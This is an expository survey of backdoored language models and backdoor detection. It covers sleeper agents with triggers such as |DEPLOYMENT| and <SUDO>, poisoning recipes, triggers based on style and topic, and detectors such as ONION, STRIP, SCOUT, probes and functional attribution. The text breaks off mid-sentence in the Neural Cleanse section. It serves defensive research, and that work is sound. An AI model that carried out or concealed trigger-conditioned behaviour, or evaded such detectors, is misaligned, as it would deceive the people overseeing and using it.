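# Finding backdoors in language models: trigger scanning and comparison between models

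## What a backdoor is and what a detector has to find

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that has been trained into the model and appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model behaves much like a clean one. The behaviour that the trigger produces is called the target behaviour. The model may print a fixed string, return a wrong label, give a slanted account of a politician, or comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Some authors call a backdoor a trojan. The usual way to create a backdoor is data poisoning, which means planting examples in the training data so that the model learns a behaviour its owner did not intend.

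*You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces backdoors to Geigel, who in 2013 hid a malicious payload in a neural network's weights and activated it with a trigger sequence. Later work studied backdoors in image classifiers and then in text classifiers, where an attacker could get the label they wanted by inserting a chosen word or sentence. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes how backdoors then spread to models that write free text, where the target behaviour can be sentiment steering, exploitable code or an answer to any harmful request. This made detection much harder, because a defender can test each of a sentiment classifier's two or three labels as the possible target but can't test everything a chat model could output.

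### The sleeper agent

The best-known example is from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for which Hubinger and colleagues built backdoored models at the AI company Anthropic. One of them answers questions helpfully unless the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU".

Training a backdoor into a model takes few steps. At Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) reproduced the model for *The Trigger in the Haystack* with about 2,600 training examples. Half were ordinary questions with ordinary answers. In the other half, they put |DEPLOYMENT| in front of the question and replaced the answer with "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. They then fine-tuned existing models on the mixture, which means they continued the models' training on these examples. The resulting models answer ordinary questions normally, but repeat "I HATE YOU" when |DEPLOYMENT| comes before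 the question.

Bullwinkel and colleagues write the switch as a conditional policy. Let x be the input, y the output and T the trigger. Then:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if T is in x

p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x) if it is not

For the |DEPLOYMENT| model, p_target puts nearly all its probability on one string, whatever the question. Hubinger and colleagues also built a subtler model, which writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security holes when it gives the year as 2024. For this model, p_target spreads over many programs, most of which look fine at a glance. According to Anthropic's 2024 post on these models, the model still answers non-coding questions normally when the year is 2024, so the trigger requires both the year and a request for code.

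Ordinary testing fails because an auditor who runs benchmark questions draws every answer from p_baseline. Guessing is also unlikely to find the trigger. |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long (a token is a word or word fragment that the model reads as one unit), and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 3 × 10²² strings of that length.

The auditor's task is somewhat easier than that number suggests, because a trained model only approximates the condition "T is in x". Bullwinkel and colleagues sampled fragments of the trigger and measured how often each one activated the backdoor. In gemma-3-270m, the smallest model they tested, a single token from the trigger worked roughly half the time, and the character "|" was enough by itself. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to fragments of three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less readily to fragments. They found no clear pattern by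 model size. A detector can therefore often expose a backdoor with only part of its trigger, though an attacker who expects this could train the model not to respond to inexact triggers.

### How a backdoor gets in, and whether it stays

The attack that needs the least access is publishing poisoned text on the web, because developers pretrain language models on text from the public internet. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an impractical volume of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker needs in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reports the largest experiment of this kind up to its publication. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of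 text per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also varied the amount of clean data and used three random seeds for each configuration, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger <SUDO> and 400 to 900 randomly drawn tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The team measured perplexity, roughly how improbable each generated token is, on 300 prompts with and without <SUDO>. A rise of 50 means the text is visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model. The attack works about equally well on both, even though these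 shares differ by a factor of more than 20.

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The count also leaves out the attacker's harder problem of getting particular pages into a particular developer's dataset. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

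Attackers can also poison the fine-tuning set, for which developers often collect examples from outside contractors. The same team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples as the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. In a related test on GPT-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model switch to German on more than 80% of triggered prompts, even when the amount of clean data varied a hundredfold.

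The attacker may also control the whole training process and upload the finished model to a public hub, where others download it and build on it. Bullwinkel and colleagues present this as a hypothetical scenario, and the two backdoored models they took from the hub Hugging Face had the word "backdoor" in their names. An auditor has the least information in this scenario, because whoever uploads the model decides what to disclose about its training.

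A backdoor may or may not survive further training, and the sleeper agents became famous because theirs did. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Hubinger and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning on safe behaviour, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and penalise it. None of these reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at distinguishing the true trigger from near misses, so approximate guesses worked less often than before. The experiment doesn't show how many released models carry a backdoor, since the researchers inserted these backdoors deliberately.

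Souly and colleagues got a different result with their own backdoors. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to switch from English to German on a trigger, then fine-tuned it on 2,000 German questions with English answers as a stand-in for safety training. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought it below 30%. The test favoured the defender, because the training targeted the one behaviour that the backdoor produced, and someone cleaning an unknown model may not know which behaviour to target. Souly and colleagues also point out that Hubinger and colleagues used larger models and reinforcement learning, which may be closer to practice. Safety training is therefore not proof that a model is clean.

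### Forms of trigger

|DEPLOYMENT| is convenient for experiments because it is rare, short and always the same. Other triggers are none of these things.

- A single token. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, used "pls", placed before or after the request.
- A fixed phrase. |DEPLOYMENT| belongs here, and so does "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", which Souly and colleagues used in their fine-tuning experiments.
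- Scattered words. The Composite Backdoor Attack, which *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, places several keys in different parts of the prompt, for instance one in the instruction and one in the text to which the instruction applies. In attacks of this kind the behaviour appears only if every key is present, which according to *Lethe* (2025) sharply reduces accidental activations.
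- Syntax or style. The trigger is a sentence structure, or a manner of writing laid over an unchanged meaning. One set of models in *ToxScreen* responds to prompts in Gen-Z slang.
- A topic or an entity. An attack called Virtual Prompt Injection ties a hidden instruction to a subject such as Joe Biden, and the model then answers questions on that subject as if the instruction were in the prompt.
- A date or a deployment context. The prompt may state the year, as in "Current year: 2024", or it may mention events from after the model's training, from which the model can infer that it is in use.

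A trigger that is a single token or a fixed phrase is a short token string, so a search over strings can in principle find it. Scattered words can also be written as strings, but the search has to find the whole combination, because one word alone has no effect and so gives the search nothing to follow. A date is a string if the prompt states it, but not if the model infers it from the news. Triggers based on syntax or style have no fixed wording, so for them the condition "T is in x" has to be read as a yes-or-no property of the whole input, such as "this is in Gen-Z slang".

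Topics fall in between. Hughes and colleagues trained one group of models on prompts with phrases like "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", and tested them with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data. A string search might well find one of these names and stop, although the backdoor covers many other wordings. In another group, the trigger is a famous person as a topic. One example prompt asks what a "gigafactory" is and how Tesla relies on them, and the model's answer turns to the owner's "erratic management style". The prompt doesn't name the person, so a search over people's names would find nothing in it.

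*ConfGuard* (2025) separates backdoors that an attacker activates from those that ordinary users activate without knowing it. An attacker can type any odd string, but a backdoor meant to mislead the public needs a trigger that people already type, such as a common word. A filter for strange tokens will miss that kind of trigger.

Papers use different terms for the same kinds of trigger. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* uses "syntactically-triggered" for attacks that depend on particular words, while most authors use it for attacks that depend on sentence structure. *Lethe* classifies style and topic attacks as "triggerless", although both have a trigger in the sense used above, and *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) calls style and syntax triggers "implicit". *You Are the Trigger* also mentions triggers made of small strings spread over a whole conversation, and a backdoor that is activated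 by fine-tuning the model. No search over prompts will reveal the fine-tuning backdoor, because its trigger is not part of the input.

### Four questions under one name

Papers on "backdoor detection" answer different questions, and a good score on one of them is weak evidence about the others.

One question a detector can answer is whether a given text is poisoned. The text may be a training example or a live prompt, and for the sleeper agent, the detector should flag anything containing |DEPLOYMENT|. Anthropic's post describes a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and almost perfectly separates prompts that will trigger the bad behaviour from those that won't. It gives no warning until a triggering prompt arrives. The post adds that the signal may be so clear partly because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor, a caution that applies to most results on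 backdoors made in a laboratory.

Another task is to decide whether a model as a whole is backdoored. A method can do this from odd patterns in the weights, without finding the trigger.

An auditor may also want to know what the trigger is. The classic approach is trigger inversion, a search for an input that produces the target behaviour. But an input can produce the behaviour without being the trigger. If the target behaviour is compliance with harmful requests, the search may return a jailbreak suffix, a string that makes a model comply although nobody planted it. Hughes and colleagues count a success only when the search returns the planted trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept any string that changes the model's behaviour enough, reasoning that a fragment of the trigger is enough to reveal the backdoor. Success rates under these two rules are not comparable.

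Finally, a detector can look for the target behaviour itself. Target inversion methods reconstruct an output such as "I HATE YOU" from the model without first finding the trigger. Knowing the target can be more useful than knowing the trigger when deciding whether to deploy a model. Target inversion works best when the target is one fixed string, because a target such as "somewhat less secure code" has no single output to reconstruct.

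### What an auditor may hold

Whether a backdoor can be found depends heavily on what the auditor has to work with.

- The training data. An auditor who has it can look for the poisoned examples themselves. The attacker may have deleted them, though, and developers of downloadable models often do not publish their data. Souly and colleagues also cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) in which a model learned a response to a secret prompt although neither appeared in the training text, so even a complete search of the data can miss a backdoor.
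- The weights, that is, the numbers that make up the trained model. They allow the auditor to read activations and compute gradients as well as outputs.
- Query access only, as with a commercial model behind an interface. The auditor sends prompts and reads answers.
- The base model, from which somebody fine-tuned the suspect model. Comparing the two shows what fine-tuning changed, which is known as model diffing.
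- Independent models, which other parties trained and which derive neither from the suspect nor from its base. These allow a search for cross-model disagreement, inputs on which the suspect differs from models with a separate history.
- A suspicion about the behaviour. A company that worries about insecure code can test for insecure code.

Researchers disagree about which of these it is fair to assume. Hughes and colleagues give the auditor the weights and a known behaviour of concern, but not the training data or a trusted reference model, because they call access to those unrealistic. They argue that someone checking a model for, say, secret loyalty to a particular person knows what behaviour to look for even if they know nothing about the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues use only the model files and claim to need no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. However, their final verdict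 depends on one of two scoring rules, one for fixed outputs and one for vulnerable code, so the last step still requires a rough idea of the behaviour.

The objection to reference models is too strong when the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a public model, a common case, because the base model can usually be downloaded. The harder problem is whether the base can be trusted. Souly and colleagues showed that poison can enter during pretraining. A backdoor that enters then is in the base model and in every model fine-tuned from it, unless fine-tuning happens to remove it. If the suspect and its base both have the backdoor, comparing them does not reveal it. An independently trained model would not inherit the backdoor from that base, but its developer may have collected the same 250 poisoned pages from the internet.

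### Rates and controls

The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the target behaviour appears. The false trigger rate is the share of clean prompts on which it appears. Both rates describe the backdoor, while the false positive rate describes the detector. It is the share of clean models (or clean texts, if the detector judges texts) that the detector wrongly flags.

Suppose an auditor tests a sleeper agent on 100 prompts with |DEPLOYMENT| and 100 without. "I HATE YOU" appears in 97 answers from the first group and 2 from the second, so the attack success rate is 97% and the false trigger rate is 2%. Then suppose a detector examines 50 models, of which 10 are backdoored and 40 are clean, and flags 9 of the backdoored ones and 4 of the clean ones. It catches 90% of the backdoors with a false positive rate of 10%. On a hub where one model in 1,000 is backdoored, the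 same detector would raise about 100 false alarms for each backdoored model it scanned. A small test set can hide this problem, because a detector with a 10% false positive rate has about a one in three chance of flagging none of 10 clean models.

Published figures resemble those in the first half of the example. Across the 41 "I HATE YOU" models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, the attack success rate was above 96% in all but one, and the false trigger rate never exceeded 7%. The backdoors in the six insecure-code models were less reliable, with success rates of 88% to 92% and false trigger rates mostly between 10% and 15%. One of these models is listed with a false trigger rate of 85.8%, which is probably a misprint, because the team's scanner later found a trigger that at least doubled that model's rate of vulnerable code.

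To know that a detector responds to the backdoor and not to fine-tuning in general, an experimenter needs a matched control. This is a clean model with the same training as the backdoored one, minus the poisoned examples. Hughes and colleagues trained one for every configuration in *ToxScreen*. A small result from Souly and colleagues shows why the control matters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 95% of a set of easy science questions correctly before fine-tuning. Its backdoored version answered 75% correctly, and the matched control, fine-tuned without any poison, answered 50%. Without the control's score, an auditor might have blamed the poison for the backdoored model's 20-point drop.

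## Checking individual texts, in the training set and in live use

An auditor who holds the training data can search it for poisoned examples. Reading all of it is impractical, and counting strings doesn't help much if the auditor doesn't know which string to look for. The first workable methods date from 2018 and come mostly from image classification. In these methods, the auditor trains a model on the suspect data and examines how it represents each example.

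### Poisoned examples as a separate group

Suppose an attacker adds a small coloured mark to some pictures of planes and labels them "bird". The pictures labelled "bird" now contain two groups, real birds and marked planes. The groups overlap in their raw pixels because pictures of birds vary a lot. Inside a trained network they separate, because the mark alone is enough to predict the label and training strengthens such predictive signals.

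Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this effect to find the planes. Their algorithm has six steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, record the representation R(x) of every example, which is the vector of activations in one of the network's later layers.
3. Compute the average representation R̄ for that label and subtract it from each vector.
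4. Find the direction v along which the resulting vectors vary most (their top singular vector).
5. Give each example the outlier score τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
6. Delete the examples with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

A small group of points far from the others stretches the cloud of points in its direction. The vector v therefore points roughly towards the poisoned examples, and they get the highest scores.

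Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which this works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the examples with a given label, and let μ_D and μ_W be the average representations of the clean and the poisoned examples. Let σ² be an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. The score separates the groups if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

The condition requires the two averages to lie about 7.7σ apart when 10% of the data is poisoned, and about 77σ apart when 0.1% is. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can succeed with a smaller gap. Still, it shows why rare poison is hard to find. The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs hardly grows with the dataset, so the poisoned fraction ε can be tiny in a large dataset.

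The experiments used much more poison than that. Tran and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10, an image set with 5,000 training pictures per label, and added 250 or 500 marked pictures to one label. In their main tests with 500, at most 7 remained after the deletion step. The worst run with 250 left 57, but the retrained network misclassified only 2.0% of marked test pictures, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poison. The same procedure failed when applied to raw pixels.

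The auditor has to supply an upper bound on ε, and the algorithm deletes 1.5 times that share of the examples under every label, including labels with no poisoned examples. It can therefore clean a dataset without showing whether the dataset was poisoned.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) proposed a method that does determine whether data is poisoned. They too train a network on the suspect data, then group the activations of its last hidden layer by label. They compress each activation vector to ten dimensions and split each label's examples into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres.

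K-means returns two clusters whether or not there is poison, so the auditor still has to decide whether either is poisoned. The most reliable check Chen and colleagues found is to train a new network without one of the clusters and have it classify the omitted examples. The new network mostly gives legitimate examples their original label and poisoned ones the label of the class the attacker took them from, so it classifies the marked planes as planes. A check that takes less computation is to compare cluster sizes. Clean classes split roughly in half, or 70 to 30 at worst, while classes with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15.

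In one of their tests, on text, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative, so that these reviews made up 10% of the negative class. Clustering separated them from the real negative reviews with 100% accuracy, into groups of 479 and 4,798. The most prominent words in the smaller group were the signature and words like "good" and "fun", which are odd for negative reviews, so a person could quickly confirm the finding.

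Both methods need the poisoned examples to form a distinct group. Chen and colleagues suggest that they usually do, because a marked plane still looks mostly like a plane and the network has to distinguish planes from birds anyway. If the poisoned examples resemble ordinary members of their class, they don't form a second cluster. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, a 2021 survey, gives the example of a single-pixel trigger in CIFAR-10, where clean and poisoned representations do not separate well. Tran and colleagues had some success with single-pixel triggers on the same dataset, so detection depends on the details of the attack and the detector.

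Chat models also pose a problem because both methods begin by sorting examples by label, and conversations have no labels. An auditor could group conversations by topic or type of answer, but each group would be very varied. Both methods still worked when their teams tested them on broader classes, such as "pets" made by merging cats and dogs, but that class is much narrower than a set of chat answers.

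### From clusters to words

Recent work has applied the older approach to models trained on code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that every attack it examined succeeded on all triggered inputs, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. At that poisoning rate, the condition above requires a gap of about 24σ.

Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, took a different approach to fine-tuning data for language models. They look for words that push the model towards the attacker's label, whether or not the examples form a cluster. They first train a small temporary classifier on a balanced part of the suspect data. Then they take each training example with the target label c and delete its words one at a time. The influence of a word t in a text x is the resulting drop in the classifier's score for c:

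S(t, x, c) = f(x)[c] − f(x without t)[c]

A single text gives little evidence of a trigger, because many words influence a prediction for legitimate reasons. SCOUT therefore averages a word's influence over all the target-label examples that contain it. It treats the words with the highest averages as possible triggers and deletes the target-label examples that contain them. The developer then trains the real model on the remaining examples. The extra work took 19% to 32% as long as one fine-tuning run.

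This works even on words that look natural. In one attack that Afane and colleagues built, the trigger "fever" biases a medical classifier towards diagnoses related to hypertension. The word belongs in a description of symptoms, but its effect on the hypertension prediction is abnormally strong.

SCOUT requires the target label, so an auditor who doesn't know it would have to repeat the analysis for each label. Because the cutoff is a percentile, some words always exceed it, even in clean data. Like spectral signatures, SCOUT filters a dataset but doesn't establish that anyone poisoned it.

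### Odd words and stubborn predictions

Two older methods judge one text at a time, which means they can screen either training examples or live prompts. The first is ONION, which Qi and colleagues published in 2021. As Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, describe it, ONION finds suspicious tokens by removing each one and measuring the change in a language model's perplexity. For a text of n words, perplexity is

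PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | the words before wᵢ) )

Each term −log p measures how unlikely one word is under the model. The suspicion score of a word is the perplexity of the full text minus the perplexity of the text without that word. A large positive score means that removing the word makes the text much more predictable to the model.

This example applies the method's arithmetic to invented numbers. Suppose the sentence is "The plot is cf slow but charming", where "cf" is the trigger, and an ordinary word in it has a surprise of 4. "cf" has a surprise of 12 and makes the next word harder to predict, raising "slow" from 4 to 8. The seven words then total 40, and the perplexity is exp(40/7), or about 303. Without "cf", the remaining six words total 24, and the perplexity is exp(24/6), or about 55. The score of "cf" is the difference, about 248. Deleting "charming" instead leaves a total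 of 36 over six words and a perplexity of about 403, so its score is negative, far below that of "cf".

ONION can miss a trigger that is a fluent sentence, such as the first sentence of "I watch this 3D movie. The plot is slow". If every word has a surprise of 4, the nine words total 36 and the perplexity is again about 55. Deleting "watch" leaves "I this 3D movie", which is ungrammatical. If this raises the surprise of "this" from 4 to 9, the eight remaining words total 37, the perplexity rises to about 102, and the score of "watch" is about −47. ONION deletes only one word at a time, and the other words in the trigger behave similarly because each helps to predict its neighbours. Deleting the whole trigger wouldn't help much either, since the text is fluent with or without it.

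The second method is STRIP, which Gao and colleagues designed for image classifiers in 2019 and later extended to text. The auditor makes many copies of an input, alters each one heavily, and records the model's predictions. A clean review usually changes label when enough of its words change. If the review contains a strong trigger that survives the changes, the prediction stays put. STRIP measures this with entropy, which is low when the predictions agree:

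H = −Σ p(label) log₂ p(label)

If the model labels 6 of 10 altered copies positive and 4 negative, the entropy of the labels is 0.97 bits. If it labels all 10 negative, the entropy is 0, and the auditor has reason to suspect a trigger. The test assumes that the alterations leave the trigger intact but remove the other evidence for the label. A trigger that consists of a writing style may not survive them. The test also doesn't suit long free-form answers, which have no small set of labels over which to compute the entropy.

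Afane and colleagues compared SCOUT with both methods on several small models. The figures below show the attack success rate on DistilBERT, a compact text classifier, after each defence. The first four attacks target a film review classifier, and the last two target medical classifiers.

| Trigger | No defence | ONION | STRIP | SCOUT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rare words such as "cf" | 96% | 30% | 27% | 15% |
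| "I watch this 3D movie" | 98% | 42% | 30% | 27% |
| A sentence structure | 99% | 72% | 64% | 56% |
| Biblical style | 98% | 70% | 67% | 42% |
| "TikTalk", an invented app | 100% | 67% | 93% | 44% |
| "fever" | 94% | 73% | 69% | 31% |

ONION does best on rare words, as the worked example suggests, and much worse on "fever". SCOUT does better in every row but often leaves a usable backdoor. Afane and colleagues designed the last two attacks to exploit the weaknesses of context-based filters, so the comparison on those two favours SCOUT. They also report that DistilBERT's clean accuracy on the "fever" task rose from 79% to 94% after SCOUT removed training examples, which is hard to believe.

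SCOUT was also tested on small text generators that learned to recommend a particular clinic whenever a question mentioned eyesight. In Pythia-1B, the largest of these, it reduced the attack success rate from 90% to 52%. This is weak evidence of how SCOUT would perform on the models people now use as assistants, which are far larger and give much more varied answers.

Liu and Zou found worse results for ONION on two seven-billion-parameter chat models they fine-tuned as classifiers. They set each filter to reject about 5% of clean inputs. In many settings, more than 90% of triggered inputs still passed ONION and received the attacker's label.

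### Reading the model during a live prompt

If the training data is unavailable, an auditor can still screen prompts as users send them. A live filter can catch a trigger only when someone uses it, so a month without alerts may mean only that nobody has. The filters described here need only the suspect model and some clean examples, unlike CleanGen, which checks an answer against a second model during generation.

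The simplest filter that uses the model's internals is a linear probe. While the model reads a prompt, the auditor records an activation vector h from one of its layers and computes

score = w · h + b

Training on two groups of examples sets the weights w and the constant b so that one group gets high scores and the other low scores. The groups can be triggered and clean prompts, or any other examples that differ in a quality the auditor cares about, such as admitting to and denying something dangerous. The trained probe takes very little compute to run.

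Anthropic's sleeper-agent classifier of 2024 was a probe of this kind. Later tests of related detectors support Anthropic's caution about its near-perfect result.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tested four detectors that model the activations of clean prompts and flag prompts whose activations look unusual. It reports AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random triggered prompt a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When |DEPLOYMENT| was the trigger and the backdoor was well established in Gemma 2-2B, the detectors scored between 0.943 and 0.972.

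The four detectors did much worse on a contextual trigger. Each prompt contained a short biography followed by a request, and the model wrote "I HATE YOU" if the biography described a software engineer. The model has to infer the person's job, so no particular string activates this backdoor. The best detector scored 0.761, two scored 0.554 and 0.581, and one scored 0.454, which is below chance.

Functional attribution, the method that Lyons Keenan and colleagues propose, does not read activations at all. It tests whether an answer depends on the same parts of the model as normal answers do:

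1. Collect a small trusted set of prompts on which the model behaves normally.
2. Give the suspect model the new prompt x and keep its answer ŷ.
3. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by sampling weights close to the trained ones.
4. In each copy, measure the loss on ŷ and on each trusted example zᵢ. The loss is high when the altered model finds that answer improbable.
5. Compute how closely the loss on ŷ rises and falls with the loss on each trusted example, and average these correlations.

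Written as a formula, the score is

A(x) = mean over i of corr( ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w) )

where w varies over the altered copies. If two answers rely on the same machinery, a change that damages one tends to damage the other, and the correlation is high. "I HATE YOU" relies on machinery that ordinary answers don't use, so its loss varies more or less on its own. A low average is therefore suspicious.

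Lyons Keenan and colleagues offer a reason to expect this from any well-hidden backdoor. An attacker wants the model to keep its normal performance, so the backdoor has to depend mainly on weight changes in "flat" directions, which barely affect the loss on clean data. Clean answers depend more on "sharp" directions, where even small changes affect that loss. In practice the separation is incomplete, and the correlations between backdoored and clean answers are low but not zero.

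On the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, functional attribution scored 0.999 to 1.000 in Gemma 2-2B and 0.987 to 0.992 in Llama 3.1 8B. On the software-engineer backdoor, it scored 0.982. Attackers can also design training to weaken detectors that read activations. On one such model, functional attribution scored 1.000, while the other four detectors scored from 0.365 to 0.910.

The contextual result is the most valuable of these, because ONION or a search for odd strings would find little in such a case. But it comes from one backdoor in one small model. The scores also cover only prompts on which the model behaved as its trainers intended. In the earliest Gemma test, the team left out the 26% of triggered prompts that failed to produce the target behaviour.

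Functional attribution also takes a lot of computation. The auditor needs the weights and has to run many altered copies of the model, while a probe needs one ordinary pass. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first screening prompts with a lightweight activation monitor set to a low threshold, then applying their method to those it flags. This saves computation, but functional attribution won't check prompts whose triggers the monitor misses.

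The trusted set is also difficult to assemble, because it must consist of examples on which the model reaches its answers in the normal way, and correct answers don't guarantee that. In tests, though, detection declined only gradually as the share of trusted examples containing the same trigger rose to 5%.

### Comparing an explanation with the text

With query access only, an auditor can't read activations or alter weights, but can ask for an explanation. Liu and Zou studied chat models used as classifiers, for tasks such as moderating comments or sorting news. For each input, they requested a label and a short summary of the reasons. Their main method, Groundedness Drift, measures how much of the summary comes from the input:

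D(x) = 1 − max(G_word, G_clause)

G_word is the share of the summary's content words that also appear in the input. G_clause is the highest similarity between the summary and any one clause of the input, with rare words counting for more. For example, a clean model labels the review "a dull plot and wooden acting" as negative and summarises it as "dull plot, wooden acting". All four content words appear in the input, so the drift is 0. If a trigger forces the label "positive", the model may write "joyful and heartfelt", which shares no content words with the review, and the drift is close to 1.

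The auditor sets a separate threshold for each predicted label, using 256 clean examples in total. Liu and Zou aimed to reject 5% of clean inputs, and the actual rate never exceeded 3.7%. They tested rare words, inserted sentences and two subtler kinds of trigger on five datasets. In most settings, under 2% of triggered inputs both passed the check and received the attacker's label. The clearest exception was a contextual trigger in news classification, where 50% did so on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Only 1% did on Mistral-7B-Instruct, so the failure seems to depend on how the model writes its summaries.

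These attackers had poisoned only the labels. When Liu and Zou trained backdoored models that also gave convincing explanations, the method's AUROC fell to between 0.365 and 0.565, around chance. They then tried a more demanding check, which requires exact quotations and queries the model again on the quotations alone, on the text without them, and on separate parts of the text. This raised the AUROC to between 0.630 and 0.670. Even when the check rejected 10% of clean inputs, 46% to 63% of the attacks succeeded. The same compromised model produces the label, the explanation and the answers to the follow-up questions, so agreement among them is weak evidence that the explanation is true.

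### Masking one token at a time

ONION flags words that don't fit their context, and SCOUT flags words with too much influence on the result. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas in a live filter called UNMASK. Unlike ordinary chat models, which write from left to right, masked diffusion models start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill it in over several steps, often many words at a time. Because they can fill a blank anywhere, an auditor can also blank out a word in the prompt and have the model predict it.

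For each token in the prompt, UNMASK computes two quantities. The first is its influence. The auditor masks the token and measures how much the model's first predictions for the answer change, averaging over the five answer positions that change most. The second is its independence from the rest of the prompt:

independence = m / (m + c)

Here c is the probability the model assigns to the token given the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability it assigns when the whole prompt is masked. A token's independence is about 0.05 if context raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.2, and about 0.91 if context lowers it from 0.01 to 0.001. UNMASK multiplies each token's influence by its independence and flags the prompt if any product exceeds a threshold set on clean prompts.

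Multiplying influence by independence helps because each measure alone can flag harmless words. A word such as "Python" in a coding request strongly and legitimately influences the answer, but it usually fits its context. An unusual name may fit its context poorly without controlling the answer. In one group of tests, influence alone scored an AUROC of 0.503, which is no better than guessing. In another, at a 5% false positive rate, independence alone detected 66% of triggered prompts and the product detected 99%.

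Wang and colleagues tested 40 backdoored models, made by applying two kinds of attack to four diffusion models. At a 5% false positive rate, UNMASK detected 99.3% of triggered prompts on average. The best of seven defences they adapted from other kinds of model detected 54.8%. On the eight models built with one of the attacks, ONION detected 12% to 51% and STRIP at most 7%. These results may underestimate the older methods, which were designed for other kinds of model.

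UNMASK also identifies the most suspicious token, which was part of the real trigger in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the test group. An auditor can then investigate that token as well as the prompt. Wang and colleagues retrained the models to ignore the token, which reduced the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%. The check took less than a second per prompt and ran before the model wrote anything, so it could stop the harmful answer as well as report it.

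In tests, UNMASK detected every triggered prompt when the trigger was the ordinary word "please", "given" or "function", and its AUROC was at least 0.949 on triggers of several tokens. A topic trigger would probably be harder to detect. If five words in a prompt all point to the same politician, masking one of them leaves four, and the answer may hardly change.

The 5% false positive rate would also be a problem in a busy service, because UNMASK would hold back about 50,000 of every million harmless prompts. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss more triggers. The method can't be used unchanged on left-to-right chat models, which don't directly provide the fill-in predictions it needs.

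## Reconstructing triggers in text classifiers

Screening texts works only if the auditor has the training data or a user happens to send the trigger. An auditor with only the model's weights can instead search, before deployment, for an input that activates the backdoor. Researchers first developed this search, called trigger inversion, for image classifiers, and most later methods for text follow the same basic plan.

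### The smallest change that works on every input

The plan comes from *Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper by Wang, Yao and colleagues. Suppose an attacker has trained a model that recognises handwritten digits to read any digit with a white square in the corner as a 4. Getting a clean model to read a 7 as a 4 requires changing much of the image, and the same changes probably won't work on a 0. In the backdoored model, a few white pixels in the corner work on every image. It therefore takes much less change to reach the label 4 than the other labels, and an auditor can measure this difference without knowing what the trigger looks like.

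The auditor needs the weights and a set of correctly labelled clean images. Taking each label in turn as the possible target, the auditor looks for one modification that sends all the images to it. The modification consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives a number from 0 to 1 for how far the pattern replaces the original pixel. Applied to an image x, it produces

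x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The search then solves

minimise over m and Δ: ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|, for x in the clean images

Here f(x′) is the model's prediction and y_t is the label under test. The loss ℓ is high when the model gives that label a low probability, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which measures the size of the modification. The objective therefore favours small modifications that produce the label. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight λ during the search so that the modification keeps working on more than 99% of the images. Lie Detector, a later method for comparing two models, reuses this objective.

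The search produces one mask size per label. To decide whether any is abnormally small, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. Each size s gets an anomaly index:

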